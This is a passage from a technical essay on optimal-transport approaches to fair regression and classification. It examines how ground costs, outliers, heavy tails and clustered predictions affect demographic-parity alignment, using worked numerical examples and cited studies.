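| Loss of $R^2$ at full parity | .0078 | .0078 |
| Share of that loss recovered at about half the distance | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The choice between W1 and W2 made almost no difference to accuracy. Before adjustment, the predictions explained .582 of the variation in outcomes ($R^2$). Full parity on the calibration data lowered $R^2$ by only 1.3% and reduced the distance on test data by more than 90%.

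The data could hardly have shown a difference, however, because the gap is nearly the same size at most ranks. The average gap (W1) is .187 and the root-mean-square gap (W2) is .190, which implies a standard deviation of about .04. If a gap is constant, subtracting a fixed amount, shrinking it by a fixed proportion and clipping it all give the same result. The study suggests that the choice of distance matters little when one group's log incomes are roughly a shifted copy of the other's, but it provides no evidence about groups that differ mainly at the top.

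Because the model predicts log income, full parity averages log incomes. A gap of .187 means that people at the same rank in the two groups have predicted incomes about 20% apart, so averaging the incomes themselves would have changed the common prediction by less than half a percent.

The recovered share is somewhat lower than theory predicts. The loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so leaving 48% of the gap in place should avoid about 73% of the loss. Part of the shortfall comes from the software, which converts predictions to estimated ranks and back whenever it makes an adjustment. This conversion alone seems to lower $R^2$ by up to .0008. Excluding that amount raises the recovered share to about 69%. All of these numbers come from a single split of the data.

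A second analysis compared White, Black and Asian adults, with a W2 tolerance for every pair of groups. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but the largest distance on test data was always between Black and Asian adults. Full parity on the calibration data reduced this distance from .279 to .082 and lowered $R^2$ by 1.7%. Comparing each group only with the White majority would have missed the largest disparity.

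### Matching people on several features

When a developer repairs features instead of predictions, the ground cost also determines who is matched with whom. In the earlier example of four job applicants, group A has one applicant with 2 years of experience and a test score of 9, and one with 8 years and a score of 3. Group B has one with 4 years and a score of 6, and one with 6 years and a score of 7. Suppose the cost of a match is $w$ times the squared difference in experience plus the squared difference in score. Matching the applicants by experience gives a total cost of $8w+25$, and matching them by score gives $32w+13$. Matching by experience therefore has the lower total cost if $w$ is above one half, and matching by score does if $w$ is below one half.

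Measuring experience in years makes $w$ equal to 1, and measuring it in decades makes it 0.01. The repaired values change accordingly:

| Applicant in group B | Repaired, experience in years | Repaired, experience in decades |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, score 6 | 3 years, score 7.5 | 6 years, score 4.5 |
| 6 years, score 7 | 7 years, score 5 | 4 years, score 8 |

Both repairs give the two groups identical distributions. But if an employer interviews everyone with a repaired score of at least 7, measuring experience in decades instead of years gives the interview to the second applicant instead of the first. Changing the unit of a single prediction never changes who is interviewed, because ranks stay the same and the average converts to the new unit along with all the other values.

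Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the cost independent of units but dependent on the sample. In this example, the pairs switch when the standard deviation of experience is more than $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) times that of the scores. A few applicants with very long careers could raise it that far. Standardizing also gives one standard deviation of experience the same weight as one standard deviation of test score, which may not suit the job.

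The weights do not always matter. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple causal model in which the features depend on one another linearly, the noise is normal, and the groups differ only in their baseline levels and overall amount of noise. The optimal map then shifts the features and stretches them all by the same factor, and it matches each person to exactly their counterfactual in the other group. Changing the features' units does not change this form, and a map of this form is always the gradient of a convex function, so it stays optimal however the developer weights the features. The weights matter when groups differ in more complicated ways, as the four applicants do.

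### Any map gives parity

Kim and colleagues also prove a more general result about how little parity itself says about matching. Let $T$ be any transport map from the features of group A to those of group B, however strange. If a model gives everyone in A nearly the same prediction as their match in B, then the two groups' predictions are close in distribution:

$$W_1(f_A,f_B)\le E_A\big|f(X,A)-f(T(X),B)\big|.$$

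Because a transport map pairs up the two groups' predictions, the W1 distance between their distributions can be no larger than the average difference between matched predictions. Conversely, when the features have a density, every model that satisfies demographic parity gives matched people the same prediction under some transport map. The ground cost thus selects one of many ways to achieve parity, and a careless choice may treat very different people alike.

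Their training method adds the average gap between matched people's predictions to the loss. They recommend the map that minimizes the squared distance between matched people's features, because it should limit disparities within subsets such as older applicants. Matched people with similar features tend to fall in the same subset, and they tend to receive similar predictions if the prediction can change only slowly with the features. The guarantee weakens when the groups' features differ within the subset.

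One test compared a method that matches people with three that do not, using German credit data with gender as the group. All methods were held to an overall gap in approval rates of about .045. When the test set was split at the median age, the matching method had a gap of .077 in one half and .045 in the other, while the other three had gaps of .116 to .122 in the first half and .048 to .077 in the second. On Dutch census data split by marital status, the matching method had the smallest gap among married people (.204, against .237 to .372 for the others) but only the second smallest among the unmarried.

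Kim and colleagues then changed the cost by adding a large penalty for matching people with different outcomes. On the Adult data, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% at one level of parity and from 82.6% to 83.0% at another. It also reduced the average difference between men's and women's error rates, from .032 to .028 and from .027 to .020. However, the matched people's features were further apart, which weakens the argument about subsets. In this test, the choice of cost changed overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point but had a proportionally larger effect on the difference in error rates between men and women.

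In *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022), Buyl and De Bie measured a classifier's unfairness as the minimum cost of moving scores between people until the groups' average scores were equal. The ground cost was the Euclidean distance between people's unprotected features. On four datasets, this method was about as accurate at a given level of parity as a simple penalty that ignored the features. It did better on two of the datasets when the goal was equal average scores among people with the same outcome. They did not compare different ground costs and left a more careful choice to future work.

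### Learning the cost

If nobody knows the right weights, an algorithm can learn them from a specified goal. Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints*, do this for matchings, such as assigning students to schools. A planner sets a target, for example that 60% of underprivileged students should attend elite schools. Their algorithm adjusts the cost until ordinary transport, with some smoothing, comes close to that target. Because the results are about matchings, they do not directly show how well a learned cost would align predictions.

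One version learns a matrix $M$ and uses the cost $(x-y)^\top M(x-y)$, which can reweight features and combinations of features. Its advantage is that people can see from $M$ which features count. Another version passes the features through neural networks before measuring distance. The two versions performed about equally well when the groups of students and schools formed two simple clusters. When one group surrounded the other in a circle, the matrix version could not bring the sum of squared deviations from the target below about .01. With two equally large groups of students, that corresponds to sending 50% of underprivileged students to elite schools instead of 60%. The neural version came much closer to the target.

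A learned cost can be reused. On new students and schools from the same simulated population, both versions stayed close to the fairness they reached in training, though the neural one lost more. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Its error bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size but includes a factor of $\exp(5R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is an upper limit on the cost and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of smoothing. If $R$ is twice $\varepsilon$, that factor is about 22,000.

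Learning the cost still requires judgment about which people are alike. Many costs can produce the same shares between groups, so Bleistein and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a baseline cost. The planner has to choose that baseline and how far the algorithm may depart from it to reach the target.

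## Do outliers and heavy tails distort the alignment?

An outlier is a prediction far from the rest of its group. It may come from an error, such as a past salary typed with an extra zero, or it may be correct, as when a list of clerks includes the chief executive. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Charpentier and colleagues warn that transport methods can be sensitive to both outliers and heavy tails. The degree of sensitivity differs for the measured disparity, most people's aligned predictions, and the predictions of the few people at the extremes.

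### One wrong prediction

Suppose a sample from the running example has 400 members of group A and 100 of group B. The highest prediction in B should be about 53.3, but an error turns it into 1,000.

| Measured difference between the groups | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared W2 distance | 125 | about 8,600 |
| W1 distance | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| KS gap | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Difference in averages | 10 | 0.5 |

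The top member of B is 1% of the group, so that person is matched with the top 1% of A, four members whose predictions average 76.7. The gap between B's top member and that average is now about 923 points. Since 1% of 923² is about 8,500, one person out of 500 accounts for almost 99% of the squared distance. The price of parity calculated from this distance rises from 20 to about 1,380. The KS gap does not change, because it occurs at a prediction of about 46 and B's top member was already above that.

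Most aligned predictions do not change either. The fair prediction at any rank is 0.8 times A's quantile plus 0.2 times B's, and below the top 1% both quantiles are the same as before. At the top, the four members of A should receive 0.8 × 76.7 + 0.2 × 53.3 = 72 on average, but they now receive 0.8 × 76.7 + 0.2 × 1,000, or about 261. The error in B's data has raised the predictions for A's best-scoring members, whose own data were correct. Alignment preserves the overall total, so it spreads the extra 947 points equally over the five people at the top, about 189 each.

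Parity still holds, since the top 1% of both groups receive the same inflated predictions and the same share of each group passes any cutoff. The predictions are less accurate for that 1% of people.

If the error had affected someone in the middle of B instead, everyone in B who used to rank above that person would drop by one place. Near the middle of the group, this would lower predictions by a fraction of a point. At the top, where neighboring predictions are further apart, B's true best scorer would fall from 72 to about 68.

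A method that equalizes only the groups' averages does much worse. The error raises B's average from 40 to 49.5, nearly closing the gap with A, so the method would raise everyone in B by about 0.4 points instead of 8. One bad entry would cancel almost the whole adjustment for the other 99 members. A squared W2 penalty during training has a similar weakness when predictions are unbounded. Its pressure on the model to shift one group relative to the other is proportional to the difference in averages, so here that pressure would fall by about 95%.

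In the algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues, the damage depends on which half of the sample contains the wrong prediction. In the half used to compute ranks, only the prediction's position in the order matters, so 1,000 does no more harm than 54. The half used to compute quantiles has 50 members of B, so a prediction of 1,000 there sets B's quantile for the top 2% of ranks. Later applicants from either group who rank that high then receive about 190 points too many. A wrong prediction for a new applicant harms nobody else, and alignment reduces the error. An applicant with a prediction of 1,000 has a rank of 1 and receives the common value at the top, which is about 72 if the sample contained no wrong predictions.

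### How many wrong predictions does it take?

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Avella-Medina and González-Sanz (2024), in *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles*, state that for the $k$-th lowest of $n$ values it is

$$\frac{\min(k,\;n+1-k)}{n}.$$

One bad value among B's 100 members is therefore enough to ruin the top-ranked value. It takes 6 bad values to ruin the 95th lowest, 11 to ruin the 90th lowest, and 50 to ruin the median.

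Charpentier and colleagues recommend constraints on quantiles partly for their robustness. But the barycenter at any rank is a weighted average of the groups' quantiles, so at the median it is as robust as the groups' medians. A rule that equalized the top percentiles would also be exposed to the same outlier. The approaches differ because full parity has to use the extreme ranks, while a developer who picks a few quantiles can avoid them. Some developers will care most about those ranks, and *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity only above a threshold.

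An estimate can also shift without breaking down. *The Influence Function of Transport-based Quantiles* (2026) distinguishes the breakdown point from the influence function, which measures the first-order effect of a very small contamination. For a quantile in one dimension, this effect depends on which side of the quantile the bad values fall, but not on how far away they are. Suppose errors turn a random 5% of B's predictions into 1,000. The aligned prediction for a member of A at the median then rises from 48 to just under 48.1, and the aligned prediction for a member of B with an original prediction of 40 falls from 48 to 47.5. These shifts would be the same if the wrong value were a million.

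González-Sanz and Avella Medina (2026), in *Breakdown properties of optimal transport maps*, show that the choice of ground cost does not change the map's breakdown point within a broad class of strictly convex costs, including every power of the distance above 1. Switching between these costs therefore would not make the extreme ranks safer. If someone corrupts the distribution that people are moved to, the breakdown point of a person's destination equals the person's Tukey depth, which is the smallest share of the starting distribution on one side of any line or plane through that person's position. In one dimension, it is the smaller of the shares above and below that position.

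The theorem guarantees less for data with many features, where almost everyone is extreme in some direction. If a group's features follow independent normal distributions with equal variances, the median depth is 0.25 with one feature, 0.12 with two and about 0.001 with ten. With ten features, corrupting 0.1% of the other group's data in the worst direction for a typical person can therefore move that person's match arbitrarily far away. But these outliers can be matched to only 0.1% of the person's group, so they cannot do this to everyone at once.

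Ordinary optimal transport must move all the mass, so it matches even the outliers. *Everything is Relative* (2021), which uses transport to audit automated decisions, warns that outliers and unevenly represented subgroups may not be matched to suitable counterparts. It suggests unbalanced or partial transport, which can leave some mass unmatched.

### When extreme predictions are normal

In heavy-tailed data, extreme values may not be errors that need correcting. A standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto, in which the share of people above a value $x$ is $(m/x)^a$ for every $x$ above a minimum $m$. The smaller the exponent $a$, the heavier the tail. The mean is finite only if $a$ is above 1, and the variance only if $a$ is above 2.

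The W2 distance between the two groups' predictions is finite if both have finite variance, but may be infinite otherwise. For example, if A's predictions are twice B's at every rank, the gap at each rank equals B's prediction, so the average squared gap is infinite when the tail index $a$ is 2 or less. If A's predictions are 10 points higher than B's at every rank, the distance is 10 however heavy the tails are.

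The rank-matching map exists in all these cases. Avella-Medina and González-Sanz note that finite second moments make such an order-preserving map the unique solution of the squared-cost problem. Infinite variance therefore calls into question the claim that the barycenter is the most accurate common distribution, but it doesn't affect parity. Infinite variance should also be rare among base predictions, because they estimate average outcomes, which vary less than the outcomes themselves. If the outcomes do have infinite variance, squared error is a doubtful measure of accuracy with or without a parity requirement.

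Even when the variance is finite, a few very high predictions can account for much of the squared W2 distance. If A's predictions are proportional to B's and $a=2.5$, the top 1% of ranks contributes $0.01^{1-2/a}$, or about 40%, of the squared W2 distance, but 6% of the W1 distance. In the running example, where the distributions are normal, the top 1% contributes only about 4% of the squared W2 distance. A price of parity measured on heavy-tailed data can therefore depend largely on which few people with very high predictions happened to be in the sample.

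The high quantiles that alignment uses are also hard to estimate. For a sample of $n$ people, the standard error of the quantile at rank $u$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f(Q(u))}\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the density. For a Pareto distribution the density at $Q(u)$ is $a(1-u)/Q(u)$. Dividing the standard error by $Q(u)$ gives a relative error of

$$\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{u}{n(1-u)}}.$$

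| Relative error for $a=2.5$ | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| $n=1{,}000$ | 1.3% | 13% |
| $n=100$ | 4% | 40% |

For the normal distribution of group B in the running example, the relative error at the 99th percentile with 100 people is under 4%.

If the groups have similar quantiles and B's weight is 0.2, a 40% error in B's 99th percentile changes the common prediction there by about 8%. Members of both groups at that rank receive the same wrong value, so the error again reduces accuracy but doesn't affect parity.

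The accuracy guarantees offer little help with heavy tails. The 2020 risk bound requires the density of the predictions to stay above a floor, which rules out unbounded predictions. Since a density has a total area of 1, a floor of 0.001 limits the predictions to a range of at most 1,000 points. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a milder condition, slightly more than two finite moments, which for a Pareto tail would mean $a$ above 2. Six years later, the theory in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* still assumes that predictions lie in a bounded interval.

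Charpentier and colleagues propose a quantile method as an alternative, but they similarly assume that outcomes lie between $-A$ and $A$. The method restricts predictions to a grid of $K$ values, and their bound on the error from the grid is proportional to $A^2/K$. If a few extreme outcomes force the developer to raise $A$ from 100 to 1,000, keeping this bound the same takes 100 times as many grid values. Their bound on unfairness also includes a term $K^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of people in the calibration sample, so keeping that term the same would then take 10,000 times as many people. The method may do better in practice than these upper bounds, but its guarantees suit heavy tails no better than the barycenter's do.

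### Scores between 0 and 1

Many models predict probabilities or other scores between 0 and 1, which avoids most of these problems. All moments of these scores are finite. In a group of 100, one wrong score can change the squared W2 distance by only about 0.01, and errors in B's quantiles can't move anyone's fair score by more than 0.2.

Rescaling unbounded predictions to the same range does not give this protection. If a developer divides all predictions by the largest, the wrong 1,000 becomes 1 and nearly everyone else ends up below 0.08, so the distortion is just as large relative to the differences between people. Averaging on the log scale helps more. In the example, it gives the top members of A about 128 instead of 261, but it also changes the target when there are no outliers.

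The best-known fairness experiments provide little evidence about heavy tails. Three of the five outcomes in the 2020 tests were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the California study used log incomes. These choices are reasonable, but the results don't show how well alignment works on raw salaries or insurance claims.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

Statisticians have developed several barycenters that respond less to extreme values. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz (2026), in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, replace the squared distance with the Huber loss, which turns from quadratic to linear at a cutoff $c$. In one dimension, the common value $q$ at rank $u$ then solves

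$$\sum_s p_s\,\psi_c\big(q-Q_s(u)\big)=0, \qquad \psi_c(t)=\max\{-c,\min(t,c)\}.$$

Each group pulls the common value toward its own quantile with a strength equal to its population share times the distance between the two values, but distances above $c$ count only as $c$. With $c=20$, a wrong prediction of 1,000 in B pulls with strength 0.2 × 20 = 4. A's pull balances this when the common value is 5 points above A's quantile, at about 82. Without the error, the common value at the top would be 72, the same as under squared error, because no distance there exceeds 20.

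Another approach caps the ground cost. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, count any distance above a limit $\lambda$ as $\lambda$. With squared distances and $\lambda=50$, the wrong prediction adds the same amount to the total cost for any common value at least 50 points from 1,000. It therefore does not shift the common value, and the top members of A keep their average of 77. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) obtains a capped cost by adding a fixed penalty for each unit of mass that the method adjusts, and proves that outliers cannot then raise the transport distance without limit.

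A capped cost is no longer convex, so the optimal coupling may not preserve order. Suppose a group's predictions are 10, 20 and 30, and the common distribution has values of 20, 30 and 100. With $\lambda=50$, matching by rank has a total cost of 100 + 100 + 2,500 = 2,700. Leaving 20 and 30 where they are and sending 10 to 100 has a total cost of 2,500, so the person with the lowest prediction would receive the highest. A developer can avoid this by using the capped cost only to choose the common distribution and moving everyone to it by rank. The Huber loss is convex, so matching by rank remains optimal.

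These methods protect against errors in the smaller group but can worsen errors in the larger group. Suppose the 1,000 belongs to a member of A instead.

| Common value at the top rank | Error in B | Error in A |
|---|---|---|
| W2 barycenter | 261 | 811 |
| Huber loss, $c=20$ | 82 | 995 |
| Capped cost, $\lambda=50$ | 77 | 1,000 |

An error in A affects only the top 0.25% of ranks, because A has 400 members. But at those ranks, the robust methods treat B's correct prediction as the outlier. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz prove that their barycenter has a breakdown point of about one half, measured in whole distributions rather than people. Nearly half of a large collection of groups could therefore be entirely wrong without pushing the result arbitrarily far. With two groups, the one with the larger share mostly determines the common value when their predictions are far apart. The same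 happens with the W1 barycenter, which the Huber version approaches as $c$ shrinks to zero.

The result also depends on whether the Huber loss applies to each rank or to a group's whole W2 distance. If it applies to the whole distance, one wrong prediction makes all of B look distant, and the method reduces B's weight at every rank. With $c=20$, this weight falls from 20% to about 5%. The common value at the median moves from 48 to 49.5, although nobody there has a wrong prediction. At the top it is 126, compared with 82 when the loss applies to each rank. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz therefore prefer to clip each rank separately, but add that reducing a whole distribution's weight may be appropriate when all of it is faulty.

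*Robust Barycenter Estimation Using Semi-Unbalanced Neural Optimal Transport* (Gazdieva, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to points with a high transport cost. The method can replace each input distribution with a reweighted version, subject to a penalty that grows with the difference between the two. A parameter $\tau$ scales this penalty, so a small $\tau$ removes more outliers and a large $\tau$ returns the method to ordinary transport. When applying the fitted map, the procedure accepts or rejects each point at random according to its weight.

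### What the tests found

Cheng and Liu simulated 100 normal distributions with centers between −20 and 20, and replaced up to a quarter of them with distributions centered between 30 and 70. The distance between their barycenter and the true one, averaged over contamination levels, was smallest with $\lambda=30$, at 6.6, compared with 10.8 with $\lambda=10$ and 10.5 with $\lambda=70$, which is almost no cap. Their method also did better than the ordinary barycenter on heavy-tailed $t$-distributions with three degrees of freedom. These comparisons overstate the method's performance, because Cheng and Liu picked $\lambda$ by comparing the results with the true answer, which a developer would not know.

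Their test on daily stock returns is more convincing on this point. Adding extreme returns moved the ordinary barycenter 0.87 away from the one calculated on clean data. The robust version was only 0.062 to 0.071 away for every $\lambda$ from 0.24 to 0.44, so the exact choice of $\lambda$ in that range hardly mattered.

Gazdieva and colleagues added 5% outliers to two of three simulated distributions. With $\tau=1$, their barycenter resembled the one for clean data, but with $\tau=200$ the outliers still distorted it. In a test on images of handwritten digits, 1% were 7s and the rest were 2s and 3s. The procedure rejected 81% of the 7s, but also 37% of the ordinary digits. It was better at detecting outliers in a set of colors, where it rejected 94.5% of the outliers and 29% of the other points.

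None of these tests concerned fairness. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz came closest, with an experiment on simulated scores between 0 and 1 in which each observation was the score distribution of one subgroup. Ten of the fourteen training subgroups were "clean", and in the other four a hypothetical classifier had given people systematically lower scores. The researchers chose $c$ by cross-validation on this mixed data and measured the average W2 distance from the resulting center to new subgroups, leaving out the most distant 15%. The distance was .138 for the ordinary barycenter and .110 for both the Huber version and the W1-type median.

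The experiment shows that a robust center can represent the majority of subgroups better, but it did not align any scores or measure parity. It also treats the subgroups with depressed scores as contamination. This could help those subgroups if a developer moved every subgroup to the center, because their low scores would no longer pull the center down. But if the developer excluded them from the alignment as outliers, they would keep the low scores that parity was supposed to correct.

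### People who are left out

Whether a method limits an outlier's influence or excludes the person matters more for fairness than for most other uses. A developer can limit an outlier's influence on the common distribution and still move everyone to it, which preserves parity. People who are trimmed or rejected get no aligned prediction, and if they keep their original predictions, parity holds only among the others.

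If a developer leaves out at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each group, the KS gap can reach $\varepsilon$ but not exceed it. A small gap can still allow a serious disparity. Suppose five of B's 100 members have predictions of 10, and a robust method excludes them as outliers and aligns everyone else to approximately $N(48, 9^2)$. The KS gap is about 0.05, but a lender that requires a score of at least 20 would reject about 5% of B and 0.1% of A.

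Another drawback of partial transport is that it removes a fixed share of the mass even when the data contain no outliers, as *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* points out. It then leaves out the people with the highest transport costs, who may be those with the largest disparities.

Moving everyone to a robust target also adds error if the extreme prediction was correct. The table shows how much alignment adds to the expected squared error in the example where group B's highest prediction is 1,000.

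| Common distribution | 1,000 is an error | 1,000 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| W2 barycenter | 378 | 1,383 |
| Huber loss, $c=20$ | 21 | 1,706 |

If the prediction is an error, the Huber version removes nearly all of the damage, since parity would add 20 even with clean data. If the prediction is correct, the Huber version adds 23% more error than the barycenter, mostly because it lowers that person's prediction from 1,000 to 82, while the barycenter lowers it to 261. Changing the ground cost can't show which case applies, but with one suspicious prediction in a sample of 500, a developer can check the person's record before aligning anything.

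## What happens when predictions form separate clusters?

Charpentier and colleagues' third criticism is that transport methods may behave poorly when predictions are multimodal, meaning that they form separate clusters. For example, predicted incomes can form one cluster for part-time workers and another for full-time workers, and a good classifier gives most people a score near 0 or 1. If the share of people in each cluster differs between groups, alignment has to move some people's predictions to the other cluster or somewhere in between.

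### A score that almost nobody had

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each has predictions tightly clustered around 20 and 80. The lower cluster contains half of group A but only a fifth of group B. Both groups have predictions near 20 up to within-group rank 0.2 and near 80 above rank 0.5. Between those ranks, A's predictions are near 20 and B's are near 80, so the barycenter moves them all to about 50.

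| Score | Group A | Group B | Barycenter | Two-cluster target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 80 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The last column shows another possible common distribution, which uses only the original scores, 20 and 80, and keeps the overall share of people at 20 unchanged at 35%. Like the barycenter, it leaves the overall average at 59. Reaching it requires raising 15% of A from 20 to 80 and lowering 15% of B from 80 to 20, so the mean squared movement is $0.15\times60^2=540$. Under the barycenter, 30% of each group moves 30 points, so the mean squared movement is $0.3\times30^2=270$. The mean absolute movement is 9 points for both, because half as many people move twice as far under the two-cluster distribution.

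The invented middle score therefore comes from minimizing squared error, not from requiring parity. Absolute error is the same for both targets, and a loss that grows more slowly than distance, such as the square root of distance, is lower when the two clusters are kept.

Among the people who receive 50, half have an expected outcome of 20 and half have 80, so the score is right on average but 30 points off for each person. For yes/no decisions, the effect depends on the cutoff. Before alignment, any cutoff between 20 and 80 passes 50% of A and 80% of B. With the barycenter, a cutoff of 60 passes 50% of both groups, so 30% of B loses out and nobody in A gains. A cutoff of 40 passes 80% of both, so 30% of A gains and nobody in B loses. The two-cluster target passes 65% of each group at either cutoff. Each of these options changes the decision for 15% of the population, but with the barycenter,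 a lender can choose which group all the changes fall in by moving the cutoff.

### Similar people on either side of a jump

Suppose predictions are spread evenly within each cluster, from 19.5 to 20.5 and from 79.5 to 80.5. In group A, the prediction at rank 0.2 is 19.9. Alignment matches a member of A just below that rank with the top of B's lower cluster, giving an aligned prediction of 20.2. It matches a member just above that rank with the bottom of B's upper cluster, giving 49.7. Aligned predictions also jump inside B's upper cluster, from about 50 to 80 at rank 0.5.

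The slope of the transport map shows when this happens. Because the map preserves ranks, $F_\nu(T_s(z))=F_s(z)$, where $\nu$ is the common distribution. Differentiating gives

$$T_s'(z)=\frac{f_s(z)}{f_\nu(T_s(z))},$$

the density of the group at the old prediction divided by the density of the common distribution at the new one. This ratio becomes very large when people from a dense cluster have to cross a sparse region. Suppose about 1% of B were spread across the gap between the clusters. That 1% would correspond to 1% of A, which occupies only 0.02 points of A's lower cluster. The aligned prediction would rise by about 30 points over those 0.02 points, a slope of about 1,500. If the gap is completely empty, the map jumps.

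Differences this small are often noise in the base predictor. An error of 0.1 points shifts the rank of someone in A's lower cluster by 5 percentage points, which can put them on the wrong side of the jump. The location of the jump is also uncertain. If a developer estimates B's quantiles from 100 people, the share in the lower cluster has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the jump in A could easily fall at rank 0.16 or 0.24. Chzhen and colleagues' accuracy guarantee does not cover distributions with empty gaps, but their bound on the KS gap still holds.

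In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. They formalized this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference between two people's results to a constant times the distance between them. They proved that this condition produces parity between two groups only if the groups are close in W1 distance. In the cluster example, that distance is 18 points. For groups further apart, they proposed a weaker version, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes as requiring similar treatment only among members of the same group.

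Even the weaker version fails when predictions form clusters, because the jump separates two members of A. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2017 footnote. They named gaps in the target distribution as the main obstacle to a continuous map, and noted that gaps arise when a group contains subgroups with very different scores.

Two members of A at ranks 0.19 and 0.21 have similar scores and similar positions within their group, but transport leaves them about 30 points apart. This conflicts even with relative similarity, which a defender of transport might invoke. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, use that term for the idea that people at similar positions within their own groups should receive similar results.

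### Ties and chance

If a decision tree puts everyone in A's lower cluster in the same leaf, they all get a prediction of exactly 20. Jitter then puts them in a random order, which decides who is in the 40% that receive 20 and who is in the 60% that receive 50. Making the jitter smaller changes nothing, because only the order matters. Charpentier and colleagues, who break ties in a similar way, write that a small enough random number has a negligible effect on predictions. This is true of the base prediction, but a random number of 0.00001 can change the aligned prediction by 30 points.

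Chzhen and colleagues' algorithm also draws new jitter for each prediction. An applicant in A's lower cluster who applied three times would have a 94% chance of receiving 50 at least once. A developer could prevent this by storing one random number per person.

Leaving out the jitter doesn't solve the problem. Everyone in A's lower cluster would then have rank 0.5 and receive 50, and everyone in B's upper cluster would have rank 1 and keep 80. The KS gap would stay at its pre-alignment value of 0.3. Giving tied people the average of their possible scores would raise the gap to 0.5. A's lower cluster would receive 38 and B's upper cluster 68.75, so a cutoff of 70 would pass half of A and nobody in B.

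Xu and Strohmer note that with ties, the best fair rule may have to be random. But this is true only of rules that use just the base prediction and the group. If the base predictor is right, tied people have the same expected outcome, so any rule that assigns 40% of them a 20 and the rest a 50 is equally accurate. An employer could order them by a second test or by date of application. Applicants could at least check such a rule, which they can't do with jitter.

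*OT-FairBoost* (2026), a method that penalizes disparity while training boosted trees, notes that the optimal coupling is not unique when predictions repeat. The method compares each distinct prediction with the average of its counterparts in the other group. In the example, the penalty would pull all of A's lower cluster toward 56 and all of B's upper cluster toward 57.5, the averages of their respective counterparts. This treats people with tied predictions alike, but it can't achieve parity while keeping scores informative unless the trees learn to split the clusters.

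### Does parity itself force the jumps?

Exact parity does not strictly require separating similar people in this example, because giving everyone a score of 59 satisfies parity without separating anyone. But those scores carry no information, and their mean squared movement is 819, about three times that of the barycenter.

The defense is correct for informative scores. If every cluster kept a single score, half of A would have one score and half another, while in B the shares would be one fifth and four fifths. These distributions match only if all the scores are equal, so an informative fair predictor has to split at least one cluster.

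The size of the split depends on the target. If the predictor preserves the order within each group, A's lower cluster covers ranks 0 to 0.5 and B's upper cluster covers ranks 0.2 to 1. Together they cover every rank, so the ranges of aligned scores within these two clusters must add up to at least the range of the whole common distribution. The barycenter's scores run from 20 to 80, and it spreads each of these clusters over 30 points, for the minimum possible total of 60. The two-cluster target avoids the barycenter's new middle score by keeping only the familiar scores of 20 and 80, but it spreads each cluster over 60 points, making the jumps twice as large.

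Zehlike and colleagues measure this effect as half the average squared change in the difference between two members of the same group, which is 189 for the barycenter and 459 for the two-cluster target. They prove that, under exact parity, the barycenter always minimizes this measure. In the example, it therefore treats similar people as well as possible on average, although it treats pairs on either side of a jump badly.

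A common target distribution without gaps would replace the jumps with steep slopes. If it spread people evenly from 29 to 89, the slope would never exceed 48, but a difference of 0.1 points in the base prediction could still become a difference of almost 5. The mean squared movement would also rise from 270 to 381.

Xu and Strohmer instead give up some parity. Under one of their criteria, people whose base predictions differ by less than $\varepsilon$ must end up less than $\delta$ apart, whatever their groups. If full alignment violates this, they prove that moving everyone part of the way can satisfy it, provided $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta$. (A stricter Lipschitz criterion that applies across groups rules out partial movement too, because it requires the same result for any two people with the same base prediction.)

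In the example, moving everyone a third of the way to the barycenter shrinks the jump from about 30 points to 10. It adds only 30 to the squared error and reduces the W2 distance by a third. But people at ranks between 0.2 and 0.5 then have predictions of 30 in group A and 70 in group B, so a cutoff of 50 still passes 50% of A and 80% of B. As with the two sliding intervals, the KS gap does not shrink until the two groups' predictions are almost the same.

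A developer could also align fully and then repair the differences between similar people. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives a formula for how small the largest score change in such a repair can be. If similar members of A may differ by at most 5 points, and two of them have aligned scores of 20 and 50, the largest change is smallest when each moves 12.5 points toward the other. Parity then fails again unless members of B with the same aligned scores make the same moves.

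### Clusters in many dimensions

With a single prediction, the map jumps at one rank, but when a developer aligns several features or outputs, it jumps along a boundary that can run through the middle of a group. A continuous map keeps a connected cloud of points connected, so a map from one connected cloud to two separate clusters has to jump somewhere. *Plugin Estimation of Smooth Optimal Transport Maps* (2021) gives conditions that guarantee a smooth map over a whole region. One condition is that the region is uniformly convex, meaning its boundary curves outward everywhere, which rules out a region made of two separate clusters.

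The barycenter can also lose the shape of the original clusters. *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Delon and Desolneux, 2019) gives an example in which one group follows a standard normal distribution and the other has half its mass at −1 and half at 1. The optimal map from the first group to the second sends everyone below 0 to −1 and everyone above 0 to 1. With equal weights, the barycenter has nobody between −0.5 and 0.5 and half of a bell curve on each side of that gap. This splits the normal cluster in two, so the barycenter is no longer a mixture of normal distributions.

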